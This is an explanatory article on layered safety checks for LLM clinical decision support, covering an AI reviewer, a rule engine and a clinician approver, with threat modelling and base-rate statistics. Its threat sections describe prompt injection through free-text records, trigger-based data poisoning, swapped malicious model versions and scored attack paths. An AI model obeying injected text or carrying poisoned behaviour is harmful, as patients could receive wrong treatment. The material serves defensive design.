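# Layered safety checks for clinical decision support by large language models

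## The system and its three checks

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a specific patient, such as a diagnosis to consider or a dose. For most of its history, programmers wrote that advice into the software as fixed rules. A large language model (LLM), a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text, can now write the advice for each patient. In a layered system, the model's output is a draft recommendation, order or record entry that nobody has approved yet. The draft goes through three checks, or layers, before it can affect the patient: a second language model, a set of fixed rules in software, and a named clinician.

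The effect a draft can have depends on where the software puts it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by the actions people permit them to take. At the decision support level, a model only makes recommendations. One level up, it may assemble earlier results, draft an order and queue it for a clinician's sign-off. Drafts can come from either level, but an order already in the queue needs only a click to take effect.

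The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support functions out of the US legal category of medical devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions. One condition is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, rather than rely primarily on them. This condition covers the software's intended purpose, not whether clinicians actually do that review at the end of a long shift.

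### From alerts to fluent text

Older decision support tools work on structured data, meaning facts in fixed fields, such as an age, a weight or a lab value. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used such tools before moving to an LLM. In 2019 and 2020, it built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic record, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though other quality work at the time also contributed to the improvement. But the trees helped only with the conditions they covered, and primary care clinicians see a wide range of conditions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), a randomized trial in Penda's clinics, adds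 other common complaints about rule-based tools in poorer countries, namely that their logic is rigid, they require a lot of data entry and they fit badly with the way clinics work.

An LLM avoids much of this. It takes the note as the clinician typed it and returns a paragraph that a colleague could have written, but the paragraph reads the same when it is wrong.

Asking the model how sure it is does not help much. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* compared models' certainty in their own answers with the accuracy of those answers. The highest correlation was 0.124, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 on 69.2% of its answers. The other models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since superseded, so the exact figures are out of date.

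*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test that supports the same conclusion. The testers simulated 1,000 headache consultations and varied how much of the history the model received. When they cut the history to 20%, the share of cases in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The paper covers triage with little or no clinician involvement and excludes aids for clinicians, so the numbers do not apply directly here, although real records also have gaps.

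In another Kenyan study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics that used an LLM. The LLM's management guidance agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 records (99%), but the physicians also found actively harmful recommendations in 115. Only 14 records were not counted as agreeing with the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 records with harmful recommendations were. Clinicians were there to stop such recommendations, but 67 of them ended up in the final documentation.

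### A patient and a draft

A fictional 78-year-old patient weighs 52 kg and has a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Her serum creatinine, a blood value clinicians use to estimate kidney function, is 1.6 mg/dL.

The model drafts enoxaparin, an anticoagulant (a drug that keeps clots from growing), 50 mg every 12 hours.

Whether that dose suits her takes a calculation from her weight and kidney function. The wording of the draft gives no clue either way.

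### The three layers

The AI reviewer is a language model that judges another model's draft. It reads the draft together with the source material, including free text, to catch errors of context, such as a drug that fits the diagnosis but conflicts with a sentence in last month's letter. It then returns a verdict, usually with a reason. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checked patient records for medication problems that called for intervention, and either flagged each record or did not. Penda's tool, AI Consult, returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore, and red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Both tools check the work of human clinicians, so their results may not hold for drafts written by a model.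 *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026), a preprint that proposes a similar design, calls this role a "contextual validator".

A rule engine reads far less than that. It applies fixed, written rules to structured facts and always gives the same verdict for the same facts. It can pass a draft, stop it, or send it to a person when a required fact is missing. It is meant to catch errors that someone can describe in advance, such as a dose above a limit or two drugs that must not be combined. In the system that *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes, a component called the SafetyVerifier checks the language model's response against such rules before the clinician sees it.

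Some evidence suggests that rules do this kind of work better than a model does. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, compared how language models and a rule engine applied the same clinical guidelines. On one benchmark, a small model working alone reached the guideline's conclusion in 83.2% of cases. When the same model only extracted the facts and wrote up the answer, and rules made the decision, the figure was 96.3%. Extraction is the weak point because, as the paper stresses, a rule engine can only be as reliable as the facts it receives. On lung cancer records, where the rules had to compute the exact stage from evidence the model had extracted, the combination got about three cases in ten right. That still beat every other method tested with that model, but it is a poor basis for treatment.

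The last layer is the named approver, an identified clinician who has the competence and authority to accept or refuse a draft and whose decision is recorded. The approver sees the draft, the verdicts of the other two layers and as much of the patient's record as time allows. The main reason for this layer is that the approver has often seen the patient too, and some errors are visible only to a person who knows something that nobody wrote down. Zabolotnii and colleagues also give this layer final accountability and the job of deciding where the AI's authority ends. The Kenyan records are a reason not to expect too much of it. People tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

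### Misses, blocks and escalations

A layer can make an error by letting an unsafe draft through (a miss) or by stopping a safe one (an unnecessary block). Unnecessary blocks can also harm patients, for example by delaying an anticoagulant for a woman with a clot in her lung.

A stricter threshold generally makes a layer miss fewer problems but block more often. When Penda's team tested AI Consult, its red warnings went off too often for missing parts of the patient's history. Korom and colleagues grant that these warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' documentation more than was practical, so the team relaxed the threshold. If it had kept the strict threshold, clinicians might have started to ignore the warnings and missed many of the problems the layer caught.

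Escalation is a verdict that sends a draft to a person instead of passing or stopping it. Not every escalation is a success for the layer that raised it, because the case is still open and its outcome depends on a reviewer who has other open cases. Zabolotnii and colleagues worry that a model that raises too many false alarms will soon overload its human reviewers.

A joint miss is an unsafe draft that every layer lets through. The system exists to prevent joint misses, but no single layer's record shows how often they happen.

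All of these terms assume that someone can tell which drafts are unsafe, but evidence from Kenya suggests that such judgments can be unreliable. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult in 2024, could score 99 of them, and rated no output as harmful. The physician panel of Agweyu and colleagues reviewed records from July to September of that year, apparently from the same version, and found harmful recommendations in 7.8%. If that were the true rate, 99 cases in a row without a harmful recommendation would occur about three times in 10,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation. More likely, the two groups applied different standards or looked at different kinds of case, and a miss rate measured by one group would be of little use to the other.

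Even with a clear standard, a draft can be unsafe because of what it leaves out. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a benchmark of 4,249 management decisions on which 76.6% of the models' errors were omissions. A check that goes through a draft line by line will not find omissions.

### Defence in depth

Long before language models, engineers used the term "defence in depth" for placing several imperfect safeguards between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause an accident.

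In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the phrase "defense in depth" to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug connected trenches so that a breach of the front line would not become a breakthrough. During the Second World War, those responsible for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the idea. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and, as a last resort, a shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. According to a 1957 report on reactor accidents, which the NRC (2016) quotes on its blog, even a destroyed core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The phrase seems to have entered safety work at Hanford in 1958, and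 in 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

The meaning of "defense-in-depth" has drifted over time. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always used or defined the term consistently. A workable definition, from the NRC's glossary entry *Defense-in-depth*, is the use of multiple independent and redundant layers so that nobody relies exclusively on any one layer, however robust.

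In medicine, people know the idea of layered defences mostly through a picture of Swiss cheese. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) recounts how the psychologist James Reason developed it over about ten years, with direct influence from the engineer John Wreathall. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) gave doctors a version in which each defensive layer is a slice of cheese. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns; others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

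Layered checks are reassuring only if the layers don't all fail on the same case. Suppose each of three layers misses one unsafe draft in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss one unsafe draft in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same drafts, the joint miss rate is one in ten, and two of the layers add only cost and a feeling of safety. Measuring each layer separately would give the same miss rates in both cases.

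*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* states the metaphor's assumption that holes open and close at random and line up by chance. Reason's own article gives grounds for doubting this. He writes that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. He also describes "latent conditions", weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system long before anything goes wrong. A single design or management decision can put holes in several slices at once.

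The three layers here seem more vulnerable to shared failures than the barriers at Hanford were. A shielding wall does not depend on the operator's logbook, but the AI reviewer, the rule engine and the named approver all rely at least partly on the same patient record. If the weight in that record is wrong, all three may use the wrong weight. The overlap between their failures has to be measured, because a diagram of the system will not show it.

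Anyone who means to rely on such a system therefore needs to know what each layer contributes that the other two do not, and how to tell whether the three together are enough. Nobody can judge whether they are enough until someone has written down what they are supposed to stop.

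## What can go wrong, and how a threat model records it

A threat model, as security engineers use the term, is a written record that lists what can go wrong, by accident or by attack, the assumptions behind that list, and what its makers decided to leave out. The method was developed with attackers in mind, but much can go wrong with a drafted prescription even when nobody is attacking the system, so a threat model for clinical advice has to cover both accidents and attacks.

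### Making the list

A threat model starts with the harms. For the 78-year-old with the clot, too much enoxaparin could cause a bleed, and too little, or a long delay, could leave the clot untreated. Someone with no right to see her records could get them, or the software could be down when her clinician needs it. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, a preprint about a model healthcare assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) rate harms from 1 to 5. Recoverable harm to one patient scores 3, serious harm to one patient 4 and life-threatening harm 5.

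The team next draws a diagram of how data moves. In the example system, the clinician's note, the lab results, letters from other hospitals and extracts from a guideline library go into the model's input. The model's draft then goes to the AI reviewer, the rule engine and the approver. The team marks every point where text written by someone outside the team enters, such as a letter or a message from the patient. This text can carry instructions, and engineers use the term prompt injection for text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. The creatinine of 1.6 may be wrong, but it cannot carry an instruction because it arrives as a number in a fixed field.

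Nagaraja and Bahsi draw eight "trust boundaries" between parts of their system that have different privileges. They treat every data flow across a boundary as a possible route for an attack and assume that flows inside a boundary are secure. This shortcut is sensible in security work but less useful for patient safety, because data that stays inside trusted software can still be wrong, such as an allergy list that nobody has updated for years.

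The team then looks for causes by working out how each flow could lead to one of the harms. An entry like "bad data from the knowledge base" is too vague to act on, so Nagaraja and Bahsi split each threat into a precondition, an execution and an impact. In their example, the system reads outside sources without cleaning them (precondition), an attacker hides an instruction in one of those sources (execution), and the model recommends a drug that the patient must not have (impact). This format also shows that a false statement in the knowledge base could come in by the same route, so one repair would help with both.

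For each cause, the team has to say which layer could detect it, which depends on the information each layer receives. A rule engine that receives only age, weight, drug and dose cannot detect a problem recorded only in a letter. Even a layer that receives the relevant fact can still miss the problem.

Finally, the team writes down what is out of scope. It might leave out a faulty scale on the ward, because checking scales is another department's job. The scale can still harm the patient, and if the exclusion isn't on paper, each department may assume the other is dealing with it.

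### Attack-defence trees for a healthcare assistant

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, the same two researchers, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), add numerical scores to this kind of analysis. They estimate how difficult it would be to attack an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls on outside tools such as translators. They worked from a design and did not attack a running system, so the scores don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

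The threat model covers three goals an attacker might have: to alter medical guidance, to obtain health records, or to cut off access to records and advice. Each goal is the root of an attack-defence tree, a diagram that branches into the ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives (OR), some must all succeed (AND), and some must succeed in a set order (sequential AND). On a typical path, the attacker first gains a foothold, such as a clinician's stolen login, and then uses it. Defences are attached to the individual steps they make harder.

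The three layers in the example system address only the first goal. They check drafts, but an attacker can copy records or overload the software without producing a draft. The other two goals need different defences, such as access control and limits on the number of requests.

The scoring uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that security teams use to rate software flaws. For each step in a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a published flaw of a similar kind and took over its ratings on four factors: how close the attacker must get (AV), whether success depends on special conditions (AC), what access rights the attacker needs beforehand (PR), and whether a legitimate user has to do something, such as click on a link (UI). Each rating has a fixed weight, and the weights give the exploitability E, which is higher for easier steps:

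E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

A step with the easiest rating on all four factors scores 3.89, the maximum. Among alternatives, the highest score counts, because the attacker will pick the easiest. Among joint requirements, the lowest counts. A whole path is only as easy as the harder of its two stages:

E(path) = min(E(foothold), E(use))

The one link between the stages is that, if at least half of the possible footholds depend on special conditions, the second stage also gets the harder rating on that factor unless it has defences of its own.

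The prompt injection path has five possible footholds. A hijacked computer scores highest at 3.89, followed by a stolen login and a malicious authorised user at 2.84 each, an intercepted connection at 2.22 and a stolen software key at 2.07. The second stage and the path as a whole also score 3.89. Severity is counted only at the root, where it adds 3.60 and brings the total to 7.5 out of 10 after rounding up.

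Four of the five ways to alter medical guidance end up at 7.5, which is not much of a ranking. Nagaraja and Bahsi put this down to their own modelling choices and warn against reading equal scores as equal risks. The scores are more useful for comparing defences on a single path, here prompt injection:

| Defences | Foothold | Use | Whole path | Cost level (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | – |
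| Secure users' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Secure all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Clean the model's input and separate data from instructions | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| Secure all five footholds and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

Securing only one of five footholds achieves little, because the attacker moves on to the next easiest. Cleaning the input is more effective and doesn't have to take more resources.

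In the last row, adding human approval to the secured footholds doesn't lower the score at all, even though it is the most expensive control on this path. Taken at face value, this means a hospital with good login security could skip human approval, which is awkward for a system that relies on a named approver.

But the formula counts only the harder stage, so an attacker who faces two hard stages gets the same score as an attacker who faces one. It also cuts the second stage's score by about a quarter for every approver, whether the approver reads the draft or just clicks. And it measures only an attacker's effort, so it leaves out catching honest mistakes, which is a large part of an approver's job. Nagaraja and Bahsi themselves keep human approval as a last resort for high-impact actions.

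The best choice of defences also differs by attack path, so a hospital can't choose one set for every threat. When the attacker tampers with the software that passes tasks between components, controls on the second stage alone lower the score to 1.62, as low as all the defences together.

### Causes that need no attacker

None of these scores covers accidents. The likelihood scale in the companion paper doesn't either, since it is based on how much an attacker must know and how difficult the attack is, and an accident such as opening the wrong chart takes no skill.

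**Invented or omitted facts.** A model can state something that is nowhere in the record or leave out something that matters. In ordinary care, 7.8% of the Kenyan records had harmful recommendations, though that figure counts harm from any cause. Test averages can hide such errors. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 690 deliberately difficult scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. The researchers work for a vendor, John Snow Labs, and newer models have replaced the best-known ones they tested.

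The automated scoring in that study also missed some omissions. GPT-5 scored the answers first, and human reviewers then checked a tenth of them. Most of their corrections concerned safety-critical cases such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts and drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to score answers too generously when sympathetic wording masked a missing safety step, and an AI reviewer could make the same mistake when checking a draft.

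**The wrong patient.** A draft can have the right dose for the weight and the right drug for the diagnosis, but be based on another patient's record. This can happen when a clinician has two charts open, or when software carries text over from the previous session. Nagaraja and Bahsi list poor session separation as an opening for attackers, but it can also mix up patients without an attack. An AI reviewer that receives the same wrong record will find that the draft agrees with it. The rule engine can help only if it compares patient identifiers. The approver may catch the error by remembering that the patient weighs 52 kg, not 90.

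**Misleading record content.** A patient's documents can contain plausible statements that are false or outdated, even when they contain no instructions to the model. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a study by the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and collaborators, published that February in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The researchers placed false medical claims in realistic hospital notes and social-media discussions, and analysed more than a million prompts across nine models. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, the models accepted the misinformation in 32% of the original prompts. One discharge note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models did not flag the advice as unsafe. Results varied with the source of the prompt,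 so the rate for hospital records alone may be higher or lower than the overall 32%.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, offers this explanation in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*: for these models, "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written." This is a problem for clinical records, where a wrong statement is usually written as confidently as a right one.

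An earlier Mount Sinai study gave models simulated cases that contained false details. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on the falsehoods in up to 83% of cases (Medical Economics, *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation*, 2025). A cautionary prompt lowered the rate, but not to zero. Mount Sinai's chief AI officer warns that a single misleading phrase can be enough to produce a confident wrong answer (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*).

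That phrase can also come from the clinician. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) tested five models with requests that rested on a false claim about equivalent drugs. The models initially complied with up to 100% of the requests, even though they had the knowledge to spot the mistake. Better prompts and further training made them refuse more often. An AI reviewer with the same tendency may accept the false premise along with the draft, unless another document in the record contradicts it. A rule engine is equally vulnerable if the false statement is in a field it reads.

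An outdated guideline can remain in the model's training data, the reference library or the rules. The viewpoint article *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outdated information online can bias a model's output. An AI reviewer trained on the same outdated texts may well approve an old recommendation. A rule engine with current limits can stop an outdated dose, but if its rules are out of date, it may allow the old dose and stop the new one.

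**A silent change of model version.** A vendor that rents a model to a hospital may be able to replace it overnight. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe a malicious form of this, in which the substitute behaves like the original on most inputs and differs only in certain clinical situations. To ward staff, a routine update could look much the same. They can't detect the change from a single draft, so someone has to log the model version with every draft. Whenever the version changes, someone also has to rerun a fixed set of test cases, because the earlier results describe a model the hospital no longer uses.

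An outage of the drafting model is obvious because no draft appears. A quiet failure of the AI reviewer or the rule engine is worse. If the software treats a missing verdict as a pass, the approver will receive a draft that has been through fewer checks than it seems.

**A tired or deferential approver** can let through unsafe advice that the earlier layers missed. Nobody checks the draft after the approver, so that advice can reach the patient. Clinicians do let harmful advice through, as they did in Kenya. The threat model should list this cause separately because it can combine with any of the others.

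### Deliberate causes

If the cause is deliberate, the threat model also has to describe the attacker. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) assume an insider with an ordinary job, such as a radiology technician or a clinical data analyst. The insider can add to a model's training data but cannot access its code or the computers that train it. Data poisoning means planting manipulated examples in the training data so that the model later malfunctions, often only when a particular trigger appears.

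Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies, in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples were typically enough to make an attack work on at least 60% of the inputs that contained the trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The team explains this by repetition. A model that goes through its training data three to five times processes 250 poisoned examples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, however much clean data surrounds them. A huge dataset therefore gives less protection than it seems to. These are laboratory results, many of them from general-purpose benchmarks with no medical content. The team also estimates, based on expert judgement, that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months.

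One of the eight hypothetical scenarios described by Abtahi and colleagues resembles the example system. A hospital adapts its model with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 100 to 200 of which an insider has manipulated. The model learns to favour a certain drug when a subtle cue appears in the case. If the drug is plausible and the dose is within limits, the rule engine does not block it. An AI reviewer built on the same adapted model may have the same bias, and the approver sees one ordinary-looking prescription at a time. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models and investigating their disagreements, but say this idea is unvalidated.

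Standard accuracy tests are little help in detecting poisoned training data. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training text made a model more likely to write harmful medical statements, although poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on common benchmarks.

An attacker can also poison the reference library instead of the model. The model then reads the false entry while it writes the draft. If the AI reviewer uses the same library, it will find the same entry and may take it as confirmation. A poisoned library is easier to repair than a poisoned model, since someone can delete a false entry without retraining anything.

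Prompt injection can be very effective against unprotected models. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) used it to obtain unsafe recommendations from three lightweight commercial models in 102 of 108 simulated dialogues (94.4%).

### A dosing specification with its threat model

A threat model is easy to write and then forget in a drawer. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, suggest keeping it in the same document as the rules that software enforces. Their example is a specification for an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's chart and may suggest doses. In plain words, it contains the following:

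- Every dosing recommendation must cite at least one source from an approved pharmacology library, in the version from the last quarter of 2025 or later.
- Information about one patient must never appear in a session about another.
- Before any dosing recommendation, the software checks the drug against the patient's allergies and current medicines. If it finds a contraindication, it blocks the recommendation and logs it as high severity.
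- The threat model is that free text in chart notes may try to bring about a wrong dose or leak another patient's information. The rules must hold even when a note contains text that looks like an instruction.
- A clinical safety committee owns the specification. The medical director and the head of information security must sign off on a new version, and the hospital keeps audit records for seven years.

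This arrangement lets anyone who wants to relax a rule see which threat it was meant to stop. The specification is an illustration, though, and nobody has tested it in a clinic. Its threat model also omits some of the threats its rules address. For example, the date on the pharmacology library guards against outdated references, but the threat model lists only hostile text, so a later editor might mistake the date for a formality.

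The rules also have gaps. They require a citation but do not check whether the cited source supports the dose. The contraindication check depends on the allergy and medicine lists being correct. No clause uses a kidney value, so the enoxaparin draft would pass even if the dose were wrong for the patient, provided it had an approved citation and did not conflict with her allergies or other medicines.

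### Threats to the example system

The table applies the method to the system that drafted the enoxaparin order. It assumes that the AI reviewer receives the same documents as the drafting model, the rule engine receives only structured facts, and the approver has met the patient. A layer "can see" a threat if it receives the information that would reveal the threat.

| Threat | Where it enters | Which layer can see it | Which layers are blind to it |
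|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Drafting | AI reviewer, by comparison with the record; approver | Rule engine, unless the fact has a field of its own |
| Omitted fact or action | Drafting | AI reviewer, if it looks beyond the draft; rule engine, if a rule requires the item; approver | Any layer that checks only what the draft contains |
| Wrong patient | Open chart, or text left over from another session | Approver; rule engine, if it compares identifiers | AI reviewer, if it receives the same wrong record |
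| Misleading record content | Letters, notes, old lists | Approver who knows better; AI reviewer, if another document contradicts it | Rule engine |
| Outdated guideline | Training data, reference library or rules | Rule engine with current rules; approver who knows the new guideline | AI reviewer that relies on the same old sources |
| Silent change of model version | Vendor's update | None from a single draft | All three, without a version log and repeat tests |
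| Outage of a layer | Network, vendor or the hospital's own software | Approver, if the screen shows which verdicts are missing | The layer that is down |
| Tired or deferring approver | Final approval | None afterwards | AI reviewer and rule engine, which have already given their verdicts |
| Poisoned training data | Training or later adaptation | Rule engine, if the dose breaks a limit; approver, if the choice of drug looks odd | AI reviewer built on the same model |
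| Poisoned reference data | Guideline library | Rule engine, if its rules come from another source; approver | AI reviewer that uses the same library |
| Prompt injection | Any free text from outside | Rule engine, if the resulting order breaks a rule; approver who reads the source text | AI reviewer, if it also treats the text as an instruction |
| Leaked records | Logins, stored sessions, outside tools | None, unless the leak shows up in a draft | All three; this needs access control |

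## The AI reviewer

The errors an AI reviewer can catch depend on what the software gives it to read. If it receives only the draft, it can judge whether the advice makes sense in general, but not whether it fits the patient.

### A review, step by step

The review has to start early enough for the clinician to act on its verdict. Korom and colleagues first ran AI Consult when the clinician sent the patient on to the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The team then made the check run when the clinician leaves a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines. Verdicts also came too slowly once many clinicians were using the tool, so engineers reworked the code until the average reply took under three seconds.

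The reviewer then receives the draft, the criteria for judging it and the patient's record, which should include the original documents. Suppose a letter from last month mentions that the 78-year-old has had a bleeding stomach ulcer. A reviewer that reads the letter can object to an anticoagulant, but one that reads only the drafting model's summary may miss the ulcer.

A model asked only "Is this safe?" has to set its own threshold. Penda's more specific instructions to AI Consult describe the clinics, summarise local guidelines, define each category of problem and give examples of green, yellow and red cases. The examples largely set the threshold. For instance, Penda used them to make sure that missing vital signs trigger a red warning.

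Criteria can also be narrow. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), a preprint funded by its author's own company, used a judge model to check only for overconfidence. The judge marked an answer as unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or plan on insufficient or contradictory information without stating the uncertainty or asking for what was missing. An answer can pass that test and still contain the wrong dose.

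Designers also have to decide whether the reviewer sees the drafting model's reasoning. The reasoning may expose a wrong step that the finished order hides, such as a misread weight, but it also gives the reviewer an argument for approving the draft. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, warn that the reasons judge models give for their verdicts are often after-the-fact justifications, and there is little reason to expect better from a drafting model. In their design, each model instead copies out the passages of the record that support its points, and the judge receives those extracts. People still found it hard to match the extracts to the points.

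The verdict needs a form that software can act on and a person can check. Afrasyab's judge returned a yes or no for each criterion, a confidence level, a reason and supporting quotations. AI Consult returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

A numerical score is riskier, as the design by Clegg and colleagues makes clear. In their demonstration, one model plays an anaesthetist and lists a patient's risks before surgery, other models play specialists and do the same, and a judge compares the lists. The judge gives marks between 0 and 1 for coverage of the specialist's risks (weighted 30%), critical safety rules (30%), correctness (20%), order of priorities (10%) and recommended actions (10%). Suppose the anaesthetist's list covers eight of ten risks, misses one critical rule, which limits that mark to 0.4, and is perfect otherwise:

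Score = 100 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 76

A score of 76 counts as "medium" agreement, even though the list omits something that could kill the patient. The design therefore has a rule that caps the total at 69 after a major miss and sends the case to a person. Any reviewer that adds up marks needs such a rule, because otherwise good marks on small points can make up for a dangerous omission.

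When Clegg and colleagues asked the model how it calculated coverage, it gave a clear formula, but the instructions it had written for the judge contained no such formula, so coverage may have been calculated another way. The researchers want ordinary program code to do the calculation so that someone can trace it.

### Same model, different model or several

The simplest reviewer is the drafting model itself, called a second time with instructions to look for errors. This can catch slips, since checking an order is a different task from writing one. It is much less useful for catching errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge, such as an outdated dose.

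A reviewer model from another company is less likely to have exactly the same gaps as the model it checks, though different models can still make the same mistake. It also applies its own standard for what is unsafe. Afrasyab's main judge was GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 3,534 of the same answers using the same criteria. The two agreed on 67% of them. GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, while Sonnet rated only 15 answers unsafe that GPT-5.4-nano rated safe.

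The gap also depended on which model had written the answers. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of "unsafe" verdicts was 54 percentage points higher than Sonnet's on answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the difference was about 5 points on answers by Grok 4.3. If a hospital tunes its reviewer on drafts from one model, the threshold may therefore be badly wrong after the hospital switches to another.

A panel of models can divide the work by specialty, as in the anaesthesia example, or vote on the same question. If the models disagree, it is sensible to call a person. But panels are harder to build than they look. Clegg and colleagues had to shorten the instructions for most of their specialist models because the long versions seemed to confuse them.

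Reviewers can also check a draft against named sources instead of relying on what they learned in training. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes software that used each drug's code to find its package insert and add the relevant text to the model's input. Without the inserts, the model's output for 19.7% of prescriptions contained at least one claim that contradicted the insert or established guidance. With them, the figure fell to 4.7%. If the software found no insert for a drug, it flagged the drug for a pharmacist instead of relying on the model's output without one.

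*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave five models a searchable library of reference material. Accuracy in finding prescribing errors improved for all of them except the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from 51% to 49%. One possible explanation, according to the paper, is that a model may fail to follow retrieved text that conflicts with its training. An exact lookup by drug code is also less likely than a search to fetch the wrong page, but it is a guess that this explains the difference between the two studies, because they used different models and measured different outcomes.

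### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of unsafe drafts that it stops, and its specificity is the share of safe drafts that it lets through. The probability that a blocked draft is actually unsafe also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all drafts that are unsafe.

As an invented example, suppose a hospital produces 10,000 drafts, 2% of them are unsafe, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

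| | Unsafe drafts | Safe drafts | All drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stops | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Reviewer passes | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The reviewer is right in only 180 of its 670 blocks, or 27%. There are 49 safe drafts for every unsafe one, so even a 5% error rate on the safe drafts produces more blocks than all the real problems together. With p for the base rate, the general formula is:

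Share of blocks that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If 10% of drafts were unsafe, the same reviewer would be right in 67% of its blocks.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. This reviewer's accuracy is 94.9%, but software that approved every draft would score 98% without catching any errors.

Liu and colleagues' results show how much the base rate matters. On its own, their model flagged 77 of 213 prescriptions. It caught all 62 inappropriate ones and wrongly flagged 15 of the other 151, so 81% of its flags were right. But 29% of the prescriptions in that sample were inappropriate. At a base rate of 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 17% of the flags would be right.

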